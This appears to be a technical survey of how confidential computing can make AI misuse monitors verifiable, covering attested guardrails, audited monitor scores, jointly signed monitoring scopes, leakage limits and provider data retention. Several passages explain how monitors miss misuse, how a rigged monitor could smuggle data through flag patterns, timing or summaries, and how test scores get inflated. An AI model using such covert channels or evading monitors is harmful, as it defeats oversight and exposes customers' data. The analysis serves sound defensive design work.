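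*KNOX* (2026) proposes a fuller record for agents in regulatory sandboxes, the controlled settings in which companies test AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Before the agent starts, KNOX turns the user's prompt into an attested policy that lists the applicable regulations, the tools and system calls the agent may use, and the expected order of its tool calls. A program checks each action against the policy and blocks violations. KNOX then produces an attested record of the actions and the decisions about them, which several regulators can verify independently. A provider could keep a similar record of its monitor's verdicts, but a record detailed enough to be useful would contain sensitive information about customers.

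### A monitor that ran can still miss

Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, a public collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The model caught 54% of the unsafe exchanges (its recall), and 59% of its flags were correct (its precision).

Out of 100 unsafe exchanges, the guardrail catches 54 and lets about 46 through, each with a valid proof that the guardrail ran. At a precision of 0.59, it raises about 92 flags (54 / 0.59 ≈ 92), of which about 38 are false.

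False flags would be a much bigger problem on real traffic. The guardrail wrongly flagged about 11 percent of safe exchanges, and the published figures imply that more than a fifth of the test exchanges were unsafe. Suppose only one exchange in 1,000 is unsafe and the error rates stay the same. In 100,000 exchanges, the guardrail would catch 54 of the 100 unsafe ones and flag about 11,000 safe ones, so roughly one flag in 200 would be correct.

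Llama Guard 3 is a small open model, and the large providers' own monitors may do far better. A customer could not tell this from the proof, because it would look the same for an excellent monitor and a useless one. Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer who can study an open guardrail can also defeat it, and that nobody should advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. They recommend that users insist on guardrails that researchers generally regard as best practice, because most users will never judge a guardrail's quality from its code.

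### Attesting a test result

A provider that publishes its monitor's error rates could invent them, or test a better monitor than the one it deploys. To address both problems for AI models in general, *Attestable Audits* proposes running an auditor's tests inside a TEE, as described earlier.

*Attestable Audits* describes an audit in three steps. In the first, which is optional, the provider loads its model into a TEE, which makes a smaller version by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantization) and issues an attestation linking the hashes of the two versions. In the second step, the provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and test questions. Neither party sees the other's files. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, publishes the score in a public log with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test, and shuts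 down. In the third step, users talk to the model in another TEE, which stops if the hash of the model it has loaded differs from the hash in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and two colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, stored at 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum, which tests summaries; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects; and ToxicChat, used here to measure how often the model itself produced toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary processor and the model at its usual 16 bits on a GPU.

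| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word pieces) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, because it needed a larger machine. *Attestable Audits* puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by the prices in the table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this difference comes from running without a GPU, and Nitro Enclaves offered no way to use one. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 100-token reply takes almost a minute, which is tolerable for an overnight test but too slow for a live monitor.

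*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system can attest to several operations on a model, including training, testing and answering a prompt. For a test, the attestation report includes hashes of the model, the test set and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. For an answer in a chat, it includes hashes of the model, the prompt, the answer and the whole conversation so far.

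A large test set may not fit in protected memory, so the machine has to read it from a disk that the host controls. If the machine hashed the whole disk in advance, the host could swap a question afterwards. PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment of reading it instead. However, AI software often reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash changes with the order. PAL\*M therefore multiplies the hashes together:

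MSH(D) = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) (mod p)

Here dᵢ is the i-th record, h is a hash function and p is a 2,048-bit prime. The product is the same whatever order the hashes are multiplied in. Each hash also includes the record's position, so if the host supplies record 7 when the program requested record 3, the product contains h(d₇ ‖ 3) and no longer matches.

These measurements added little time in a test. They lengthened an MMLU run with Llama-3.1-8B from 7.73 to 7.93 minutes with the questions in memory, and from 7.80 to 8.78 minutes with the questions on disk. The slowdown was proportionally much larger for a single prompt, which took 43 seconds with a proof instead of 15, because the software first hashed all 15 gigabytes of the model. Over a session of 50 prompts, the same work added 29 seconds to 227. A monitor that runs all day could hash its weights once at startup.

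### Could an attested score show that a monitor works?

If an auditor's test report and the report for a customer's conversation contain the same monitor hash, the customer knows that a monitor with a known score read the conversation. The customer would then have some evidence of the monitor's quality, which Proof-of-Guardrail alone cannot provide. *Attestable Audits* and PAL\*M both tested general-purpose models, but the procedure for a monitor would be nearly the same. The auditor would supply conversations labeled as safe or unsafe, and the TEE would publish the monitor's recall and false alarm rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says TEEs might offer regulators proof that a particular safety evaluation produced a particular result. It also says that deploying TEEs on AI chips to the standard required for governance still needs research and development.

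The score applies only to the configuration the auditor tested, so the hash has to cover the monitor's threshold and written instructions as well as its weights. A score for a quantized monitor may not carry over to the full version. *Attestable Audits* can prove that the quantized model came from the full one, but not that the two make the same mistakes.

The choice of test matters even more. A provider that has seen the questions can train its monitor on them, and the attestation will still certify the inflated score. Even without training on the questions, a provider could test many versions and deploy the one that scored best. *Double Blind Evals* notes that one leading AI company tested 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. To prevent both problems, the auditor should keep the questions secret, limit the number of attempts and log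 every result.

A TEE can hold both secret test questions and a secret monitor, and *Double Blind Evals* reports a first trial of this kind. Google, the evaluation institute AVERI, the benchmark organization MLCommons and others tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100, using prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm, so a similar set could be used to test a misuse monitor.

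AVERI had to accept some compromises. Google was supposed to hide only code built from an approved list of functions that cannot send data out. But Gemini depends on proprietary components that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. Google, the company under test, also ran the service that verified the attestation. The participants found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

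Test size also limits what an auditor can learn. With 100 unsafe conversations, a measured recall of 0.54 is accurate only to about ten percentage points either way. Examples of the most serious misuse are scarce, so the categories that matter most may have the least reliable scores. People who misuse models also change their methods, so a good score on old attacks may be a poor predictor of how well the monitor catches current ones.

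*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proposes a method meant to avoid testing messages one by one. It takes a region of a classifier's internal representation, meant to contain harmful text, and determines mathematically whether every point in it scores above the threshold. An exact answer is possible because the last step of these classifiers turns a raw score into a number between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. Three toxicity classifiers were trained for the study, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For all three, every arrangement of regions tried contained points that did not score above the threshold. Such points need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so the result does not establish how often the classifiers would fail in use, but it suggests that a clean mathematical guarantee is some way off.

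An attested score on a secret test would still be much better than a provider's unsupported claim. It would be fairly good evidence about the monitor's ordinary errors on the kinds of conversation in the test, but weak evidence about how well it catches determined people who look for what the test left out. An auditor would have to repeat the test with new questions, and each new version of the monitor would need its own score.

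### Running this at a large provider's scale

A provider may be able to prove that a monitor ran without moving its main model into a TEE. In Jin and colleagues' prototype, the wrapper and the agent ran inside the enclave, while the model the agent called, GPT-5.1, ran outside it. A provider could similarly run a wrapper and a monitor on protected machines and the main model on ordinary ones. This arrangement would support the execution claim but do little for the retention claim, because the main model would process conversations on unprotected machines.

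Running a monitor confidentially is easiest when it fits on one GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured throughput losses of 4 to 8 percent on an H100, which shrank as inputs and batches grew. On the newer Blackwell GPUs, published losses range from almost nothing to more than half, and nearly all the figures come from companies that sell confidential computing. NVIDIA reports a loss of 1 to 7.5 percent for a model with 397 billion parameters. Yin and Wang (2026), of the company Phala, found losses of 13 to 27 percent. In measurements at Tinfoil, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that the delay between tokens rose by about 1 percent with software adapted to confidential mode, but more than doubled with unadapted software when few requests shared the hardware.

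Most of the disagreement comes from differences in software. Confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic, but it slows communication with the main processor. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of writing an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software can remove most of this delay by recording a long sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. It can also stop the scheduler from waiting each time a token comes back from the GPU. Adapting the software cut the throughput loss on a single GPU from 35–39 percent to under 1 percent.

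Monitors read a great deal and write very little. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14 percent when the model wrote 256 tokens and 1 percent when it wrote 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while processing the prompt, and the resulting delay is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. A monitor that replies with only a category and a severity might therefore lose more than 14 percent if it needs eight GPUs. A single GPU has no such traffic, which is a good reason to keep the monitor small enough to run on one.

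Larger monitors are also possible because confidential GPUs can now work together, although *Attestable Audits* reported in 2025 that they could not. Eight Hopper-generation GPUs, such as the H100, can form one protected group, but Verma and Drean point out that the links between them carry unencrypted data. NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers now encrypt those links among up to eight GPUs. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which had entered production by June 2026 according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. This gives a checker many more components to verify. The program of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included an NVIDIA talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system.

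Traffic between servers is harder to speed up. Ordinarily a GPU can send data straight to a GPU in another server, but Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this on the B200. The data has to pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Some providers read prompts on one set of servers and write answers on another, which requires fast transfers between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be more difficult in confidential mode but did not measure the effect. A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, once hardware and drivers support it. Until then, a provider that wants to run its main model in a TEE may have to change how it serves that model, but a monitor that fits on one server avoids the problem.

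## What the monitor looks for and reports

A language model can monitor conversations by checking them against a written description of what to flag. If somebody replaces a description of attempts to make a biological weapon with one of political views, the same program with the same weights will look for political views instead. Customers normally cannot see the description, so they depend on the contract to limit what the provider searches for.

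Even a monitor instructed to look only for weapons work might reveal a customer's business plans in the text of its alerts. To support the scope claim, a provider has to show both what the monitor looks for and how much information its reports can contain.

### A plan that both sides sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes that the provider and the customer agree on the scope in advance and let a TEE enforce it. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps of the computation and the permitted outputs. An open-source language model then carries out the plan inside the TEE. The software never evaluates a query outside the agreed scope, and both sides must sign again to change that scope. The paper calls this Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring and presents it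 mainly as a way to combine safety monitoring with zero data retention, although in practice the provider would still store encrypted conversations.

The protocol builds on a broader argument by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a capable model can act as a trusted third party, like a lawyer who reads both sides' confidential papers and tells them only the answer they agreed to share. They call this setting a trusted capable model environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on inputs and outputs. The model must keep nothing between uses and be good enough at the task, and information must follow fixed paths that the parties can verify.

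In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords unencrypted. The model reads the company's code, and the regulator learns only "YES" or "NO". Cryptographers have long had ways to compute an exact function of two parties' secrets, such as which of two people is richer. But nobody can write "is this person planning a cyberattack?" as an exact function. A language model can try to answer that question, though with a weaker guarantee, because the answer depends on the model's judgment.

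Another of their examples applies directly to secret monitors. A public model reads private code during attestation and reports whether the code violates a user's stated concerns. A provider could have its monitoring prompt checked in the same way. The customer would sign a general policy, and an open model inside the TEE would confirm that the provider's exact prompt complies with it. The provider could then keep the prompt secret, which is an advantage over publishing it.

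### An example plan, node by node

The protocol's designers also built an open-source prototype, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on Tinfoil's service. Each plan is a list of steps. Some name a particular open model and the rules it must follow, and others are short Python programs whose exact text both sides sign.

In the example plan, a user named Alice supplies a batch of her own chat messages. A fictional AI company, OpenBrain, may ask what percentage of the conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. The plan has four nodes:

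- *Node 0* checks the question. The open model Gemma 4 31B compares OpenBrain's prompt with the published monitoring policy and answers VALID or INVALID. If the answer is INVALID, the run stops there.
- *Node 1* applies the approved prompt to Alice's messages and sorts the conversations.
- *Node 2* is ordinary code. It searches the result for patterns that look like personal information, and it enforces a minimum group size of three.
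- *Node 3* checks the result against the policy. OpenBrain receives the counts only if this check also returns VALID.

If OpenBrain asked which conversations mention a trade union, node 0 should stop the run. But node 0 is a language model, and some questions are harder to classify. Under a policy that allows searches for threats to laboratories, a prompt about "people organizing against a biotech company" might pass, even though it would mostly find protesters. OpenBrain could also test different wordings on its own copy of the model before submitting one.

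The customer could avoid relying on node 0 by signing the exact prompt. That would be safer, but the customer would have to see the prompt and approve every rewording. An auditor could do this for many customers at once, as with the secret weights and instructions discussed earlier.

The prototype in this example produces statistics and sets a minimum group size to keep individual conversations out of the result, but a misuse monitor has to report individual cases. If one person in a company asks for help with a nerve agent, a rule that suppresses groups smaller than three would hide the request the monitor is meant to find. A misuse monitor would have to drop that rule and limit its output in some other way.

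Joint signatures also make it harder for the provider to respond to new threats. If criminals develop a new method of attack, the provider cannot search a customer's traffic for it until the customer signs a new plan, and the customer might take months or refuse. The provider could make signing a condition of service. Customers would then have little choice, but the provider still could not widen the scope of monitoring without their knowledge.

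### How much can a one-bit answer reveal?

Ordinary code at the output can restrict every answer to yes or no, so at most one bit leaves per run. This is the design's strongest guarantee because it depends on a few lines of code that anyone can read, not on how the model behaves.

However, the limit applies to each run separately. Over 10,000 runs, the monitor can release up to 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, enough for about 200 words of plain text. If the monitor runs once per exchange, a large customer might reach 10,000 runs quickly. A rigged monitor could copy out a confidential memo by flagging an exchange for each 1 in the memo's binary encoding and leaving an exchange unflagged for each 0.

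If a provider wants more than a yes or no, the limit on how much information each run can release must be looser. For example, if each report gives either "no flag" or one of eight categories with one of four severities, there are 33 possible outputs, so each run could release about five bits (log₂ 33).

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, limits the number of questions as well as the answers. Rowstron works at ARIA, a British government research agency, and designed the system for audits of private data such as source code. A model in a TEE reads a company's files and answers an outsider's questions with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The most that an outsider can learn in one session is

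leak ≤ K × log₂ |A|

where K is the number of questions and |A| is the number of possible answers. With four answers, each reply carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can release at most 80. That is too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key. But four sessions would allow 320 bits, so the company also has to limit how often the outsider can come back.

A rigged model could also leak information through timing, for example by replying slowly for 1 and quickly for 0. Rowstron suggests giving every answer the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this. Such a delay could work for a monitor that reviews traffic afterwards, but not for one that has to block a dangerous answer before the user sees it.

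A monitor also cannot stop after 40 exchanges, but its output code could limit the number of flags. Suppose the code allows at most 10 flags in 10,000 exchanges. There are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose which exchanges to flag, so a rigged monitor could release at most about 111 bits, compared with 10,000 without the limit. This limit requires a monitor that rarely raises false alarms. Llama Guard 3, which wrongly flagged about 11 percent of safe exchanges in the test described earlier, would typically use up its 10 flags within the first hundred exchanges. The code would also have to remember the count after a restart, and a dishonest host might reset the count by restoring an old copy of the disk.

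Bits measure only the amount of information, not its value. One bit is enough to reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

### Why free text is harder to control

Reviewers would prefer a written explanation to a single bit. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) tested how well software can keep secrets out of such text. Duddu and He describe their system as the first implementation of an idea like Shumailov's. In one application, a model in a TEE reads a document containing sensitive details, and other people ask it questions about the document.

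Running the model in a TEE did not stop it from revealing the details in its answers. When Duddu and He asked questions designed to extract them, two of the three models they tested leaked in every answer and the third in more than half. They then trained the models to resist such questions and had a second model, Qwen3-8B, check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. Leakage fell to between 1 and 3 percent for those questions and to at most 5 percent for questions that asked the model to describe or spell out a secret indirectly.

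That is a large reduction, but even a 1 percent rate would mean 100 leaks in 10,000 answers. The true rate may also be higher, because Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to check the answers and to judge whether a paraphrased secret remained, so the judge might miss the same leaks as the checker. Checking each answer took 8.6 seconds, while producing it took two or three. For a monitor whose provider the customer does not trust, a short list of permitted outputs is faster and safer.

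Google limits the output in a different way. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which a language model inside TEEs sorts people's AI conversations by subject, and the company's analysts see only totals with random noise added. The noise meets a standard called differential privacy, which means the published totals would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. This protects each person whatever the analysts ask, so Google doesn't have to restrict their questions as a signed plan does. Outsiders can check, without the company's cooperation, whether the system keeps to these limits.

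Google uses the system in production, so externally verifiable limits on a model's output are already practical for usage statistics. The same method would not work for catching misuse, because differential privacy is designed to prevent anyone from singling out an individual.

### Signals hidden in false alarms

If the monitor uses an open model, both sides can inspect the model that will judge the conversations, but so can the people whose conversations it monitors. A provider or regulator might therefore prefer a closed model.

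The customer then has to worry again that a secret classifier could be disguising other findings as cyber alarms. If an alarm was actually triggered by a conversation that mentioned a planned takeover, the customer could appeal and prove the alarm false, but the provider would already know about the takeover.

One could argue that the leak is small and may be acceptable, but a stronger reply is to use several models. Five companies in five countries could each supply a closed model, and the output code would release an alarm only if at least three models agree. Three of the companies would then have to collude to send a hidden signal.

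Voting could also make the monitor more accurate. If each of the five models had Llama Guard 3's error rates and made mistakes independently, a majority vote would reduce false alarms from 11 percent of safe exchanges to about 1 percent and raise the share of unsafe exchanges caught from 54 to 57 percent. Real models learn from similar data and share many mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. The provider would also have to run five models instead of one.

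The vote protects only against dishonest models. All five would receive the same prompt, and if it includes a request outside the scope, five honest models will agree on an answer that the provider should not receive.

### Disputing an alarm

Even an honest monitor will raise false alarms, and the provider sees only a yes. The prototype's designers propose an appeals process inside the TEE, which assumes that if an alarm is false, some piece of context must show it. The customer gets a fixed period to supply that context. They can make a small correction to the data and run the monitor again. For example, fixing a spelling mistake might clear the alarm. They can also propose a second question whose answer would explain the first. If the monitor flagged the name of a public figure, the customer could ask whether it is also the name of an internal product.

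Both sides also sign the prompts for appeals, so the provider cannot use an appeal to ask about something else and the customer cannot rewrite the rules.

A dishonest customer could still keep submitting small edits until the alarm goes away, so the designers add an append-only public ledger. The software records each rejected query, each appeal and the outcome there. When an appeal succeeds, it also records a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." An honest customer's ledger would show an occasional correction, while someone searching for a way past the monitor would leave a long series of failures.

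However, the summary weakens the limit on output. A language model inside the TEE writes it, and the ledger is public. Four words from a vocabulary of 4,096 can carry 48 bits, far more than the single bit the output filter allows. The designers could fix this by having the model choose from a short list of standard reasons.

The designers expect this process to settle nearly any dispute, and argue that it lets the provider make the monitor more sensitive. That seems too optimistic, because the evidence that clears someone is often outside the conversation. A security tester who asks for help breaking into a network may have the owner's written permission, but a model in a TEE has no good way to tell a genuine contract from a forged one. There may also be far too many appeals if the monitor raises false alarms as often as Llama Guard 3 did.

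In Rowstron's design, the outsider receives only the verdict, while the audited company receives the model's full reasoning in encrypted form. The company can show that reasoning to a court if there is a dispute. A misuse monitor built the same way would give the customer the explanation and the provider only the one-bit verdict.

OpenAI has not settled this question either. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads the company's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of building monitors that protect privacy.

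### Plain-language rules

Two companies can sign the same monitoring plan and still disagree about what its rules mean. For example, they might agree to flag "attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities" and later disagree about whether that includes a university course on computer security. A matching hash would confirm that the plan's wording hasn't changed, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Shumailov and colleagues consider this problem partly unavoidable, because human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model computed exactly what the parties meant.

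Rowstron tested a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and a simulated TEE to answer five questions about the published code of each of 21 computer science papers. Two of the questions were whether the code matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the system correctly answered no to both in all 21 cases.

The other three questions were only about the code, such as whether it was complete and whether it was good enough for production. The code had not changed, so the answers should have stayed the same, but 18 of the 63 (29 percent) changed. Rowstron's figure of less than 20 percent is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. The changed answers appeared to be the borderline ones. In a misuse monitor, people are also likely to argue about the borderline conversations.

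More specific rules would help. "The monitor may send the provider a severity level, but no names" leaves less room for argument than "the monitor respects privacy", though a model still has to interpret it. The sandbox system *KNOX*, for example, describes each action by its sender, its receiver, the person the data is about, the type of data and the conditions for passing it on. A language model then judges whether the action complies with the regulations.

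The two sides could also attach labeled examples to the plan, including the security course as something the monitor should ignore. The prototype includes a tool that estimates how many false alarms and misses different wordings would produce. The plan also has to name the exact model, because the same wording may produce different results with a new one. Upgrading the model therefore counts as a change of scope and needs new signatures, even if the rules stay the same.

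### A prototype, with no known deployment

Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring is still a prototype. It can run the example plans from start to finish in a real TEE, but anyone can sign in to the public demonstration as either party and see both sides' data. It may also lose plans and data when the TEE restarts. Nobody with a reason to cheat has tried to break it. No AI provider appears to have adopted jointly signed monitoring plans.

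The closest commercial system is OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which sends the company only a narrow signal. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the data can stay on the customer's systems, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Customers can share data with OpenAI to support an appeal.

凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the system as half of a product called Private Intelligence. The other half, Private Inference, uses confidential computing to isolate customers' data while a model runs. On November 25, 2026, Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing it.

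Like a signed plan, Private Safety Processing reports little, but neither account mentions customers approving what it looks for. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that such a system is entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. To verify its scope, customers would need to confirm which activities trigger a signal and learn when OpenAI changes that list.

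## Whether the provider keeps or passes on more than it says

A monitor that reports a single bit to the provider could run beside a logging tool that copies every prompt to a disk. Limits on the monitor's reports are therefore little evidence of what the provider retains. To verify the retention claim, a customer needs evidence that no other readable copy of the text exists, and no chip can sign a statement covering every disk the provider owns.

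Confidential computing offers an indirect argument instead. If only one program could ever read the text, and that program neither kept it nor sent it on, then nobody else can have a readable copy. The argument needs four premises:

1. The user's device encrypts the text to a key that only the attested program holds.
2. The program has no way to store or send the text except the declared one.
3. Nobody can change the program unnoticed.
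4. The chip does not leak what the program reads.

Encrypted copies may still exist on the networks that carry the message, but they are useless without the key. All four premises can fail without an attack on the hardware, and some of these failures are legal.

### Where the encryption ends

Ordinary web encryption protects text only as far as the first machine that decrypts it. At a large service, that machine may be a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of the service that runs its larger AI models, warns that a load balancer may end up logging thousands of requests during troubleshooting. The AI server behind it could still produce a valid attestation report, because the logged requests would be on a different machine.

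Apple's devices encrypt each request directly to the keys of servers they have checked, so the load balancers cannot decrypt it. Cohere does the same with a key pair that it generates inside the TEE and replaces from time to time. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes a Stanford prototype that creates a new key for every session, so a thief who later obtains a long-term key cannot use it to read earlier conversations.

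The device also has to encrypt the text so that only the machine it checked can read it. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attested TLS, which combines attestation with web encryption, does not guarantee this. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker could divert a connection so that the user verified a genuine server but sent the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, is now building formal verification into its work on the protocol.

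Encrypting the message itself to the attested key should be safer in principle, because a machine without the private key cannot read the message even if the network delivers it there.

### Exits that nobody hides

A program can hold the only key to a user's data and still pass all of that data on. The OpenClaw bot described earlier did this openly when it sent its user's prompts to Anthropic, whose retention terms then applied to them.

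Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat containment as a separate, optional requirement of confidential inference. Containment means customers can trace their data through the program and confirm that nothing saves, copies or logs it in a way that allows later access. Without containment, the data may still be safe, but customers have to trust the model owner that it is.

To trace the data, a reviewer has to list every way it can leave. Connections to other servers are obvious, but it is easier to overlook disks, crash reports, performance logs and prompt caches, which keep the processed form of a long prompt so that the next request can reuse it. The reviewer can then assess how much information could leave by each route. A count of requests served reveals almost nothing about their content, while a free-text error message can contain a whole prompt.

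Web search is a harder case. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI model on WhatsApp through Private Processing. The model can search the web during the chat. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that users can turn search off and that Meta says it does not link searches to the user's identity. But a useful query has to contain something from the conversation. A query that names a rare disease and a clinic in a small town might identify the person who asked, even with no account attached.

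The destination could also be another TEE. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged conversations to a second private system that decides what to do about them. The customer would have to check that system's software as well, and the software of anything it forwards data to.

### Changes after launch

Even after a customer has checked every way data can leave a service, an honest company might accidentally create a new one. Apple gives two examples. A new version of the service might add routine logging that captures user data, or an administrator might back up a live server during an outage and copy user data with everything else.

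The attestation check would detect the new version, but it might miss the administrator's backup if the approved software already included a tool for emergency access. Apple leaves remote shells and debugging tools out of these servers. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while the server is running.

Gloria Z points out that without such restrictions, an attacker who compromised the operating system could replace programs or settings after launch. Attackers can also exploit inputs that the measurement doesn't cover, as Trail of Bits found in Meta's system.

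Frequent checks are of limited help because much of even a new report describes what the machine loaded at startup. On AMD machines, Cohere's checking program sends a new random number each time it fetches a key. On Intel machines, the signed result expires after a few minutes. Cohere says the result therefore reflects the machine's current state. These measures do rule out an old report, but a new one would not normally show that somebody had taken over the operating system an hour earlier.

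In some cases the customer cannot read all the software. Biderman and colleagues ran their prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose virtual machine code was closed-source. They acknowledge that their demonstration therefore required trust in Azure, even though the design was meant to make trust in the cloud company unnecessary.

### What the chip and the traffic reveal

Biderman and colleagues assume that the chips and their firmware work, and say that they trust NVIDIA and AMD. This assumption is not always safe, because researchers have read protected memory on several kinds of chip.

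Even with a perfect chip, the operator can see when a request arrived, how large it was, and how long the answer took. Gloria Z warns that someone who compares known requests with the traffic on a machine might work out who sent what.

Message length can also reveal a monitor's decisions. Encryption usually hides a message's content but not its size. If a refusal is 60 bytes and a typical answer is 3,000, anyone watching the network can guess which requests the monitor blocked. The software can prevent this by padding every answer to a common size, but this means sending more data.

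Apple and Meta both try to prevent requests from being linked to the people who send them. Each sends requests through a relay that another company operates. The relay can see the user's network address but not the request, while Apple's or Meta's servers receive the encrypted request without the address. Apple also gives each request a single-use credential, which shows that the request is authorized but not who made it. These protections fail if the relay company and the provider compare their records. According to Christakis and Swire, the security firm NCC Group identified this as a remaining risk when it audited Meta's message summaries.

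Cohere's Model Vault cannot provide this kind of anonymity, because each customer gets a dedicated deployment. Suppose a bank's traffic triples on the three nights before it announces a merger. Whoever runs the load balancer cannot read the bank's documents, but could see the surge and record it. Keeping that record would not break a retention promise that covers only prompts and answers.

### Four private AI services

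Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere all offer services that aim to keep the company itself from reading users' data. Gloria Z includes Google's among several designs already in production that follow a consistent pattern, and notes that Google's design provides for protected regions on AI chips as well as on the main processor. That pattern mainly restricts who can read the data. To judge whether data is retained, an outsider also needs to know what the protected software stores and sends out, and the services from Apple, Meta and Cohere differ on this.

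| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing | Cohere Model Vault, encrypted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data kept after the answer | None | None | No retention period given |
| What outsiders can inspect | Every production software image, a log of measurements, some source code | A log of hashes, binaries for eligible researchers, two audits | Source code, reproducible builds, signed records of approved versions |
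| Misuse monitoring inside the TEE | None described | The model's own refusals, plus classifiers | None described |

**Apple** makes the most detailed promises about deletion. Its servers delete a request's data after answering it, and regularly recycle the memory that handled it in case anything remains. They also encrypt their disks with a random key that changes at every restart and that nobody saves, so if a bug wrote a prompt to disk, the prompt would become unreadable when the server restarted. The servers have no general-purpose logging system, and the only log entries and metrics that can leave them are those Apple specified in advance.

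Apple also promises to use the data only to fulfill the user's request. Read literally, this promise would rule out a monitor that reports misuse to Apple, but it might allow a filter that only refuses to answer.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the service's extension to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone there to stop an attacker with privileged access. It also subjects the firmware and the host's operating system to its transparency rules, so researchers can inspect software that an ordinary TEE design would treat as hostile. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so the earliest users of the Google machines did not yet have all of them.

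WhatsApp's system originally handled only message summaries and writing help, but Incognito Chat extends it to whole conversations. Christakis and Swire report that the TEE purges the text from memory after each request and writes nothing to disk, and that the chat disappears when the user leaves it. As a result, users have no conversation history, and the model doesn't remember earlier chats.

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service and confirmed from its source code that it keeps nothing between requests. This is good evidence about the summary service, but it applies to Incognito Chat only to the extent that the two features share the same software.

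**Cohere's** documentation describes in detail how customers can verify who can read their data, but it has little about storage. It gives no retention period and mentions no misuse monitor. At the launch, the company's director of serving inference told Kerner that nobody, including Cohere, could access customer data. If that is true, Cohere has no readable copy. But the protected software could still store encrypted data that it might later decrypt. Customers can look for such storage in the source code, which Cohere describes as open, and it would help them if the documentation also listed what the software keeps.

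### Monitoring text that the provider cannot read

Providers usually moderate chatbots with classifiers, human reviewers, and sometimes referrals to the police. As Christakis and Swire argue, all of these require the provider to have the text in readable form. If the provider cannot read a conversation, any monitor has to work inside the TEE.

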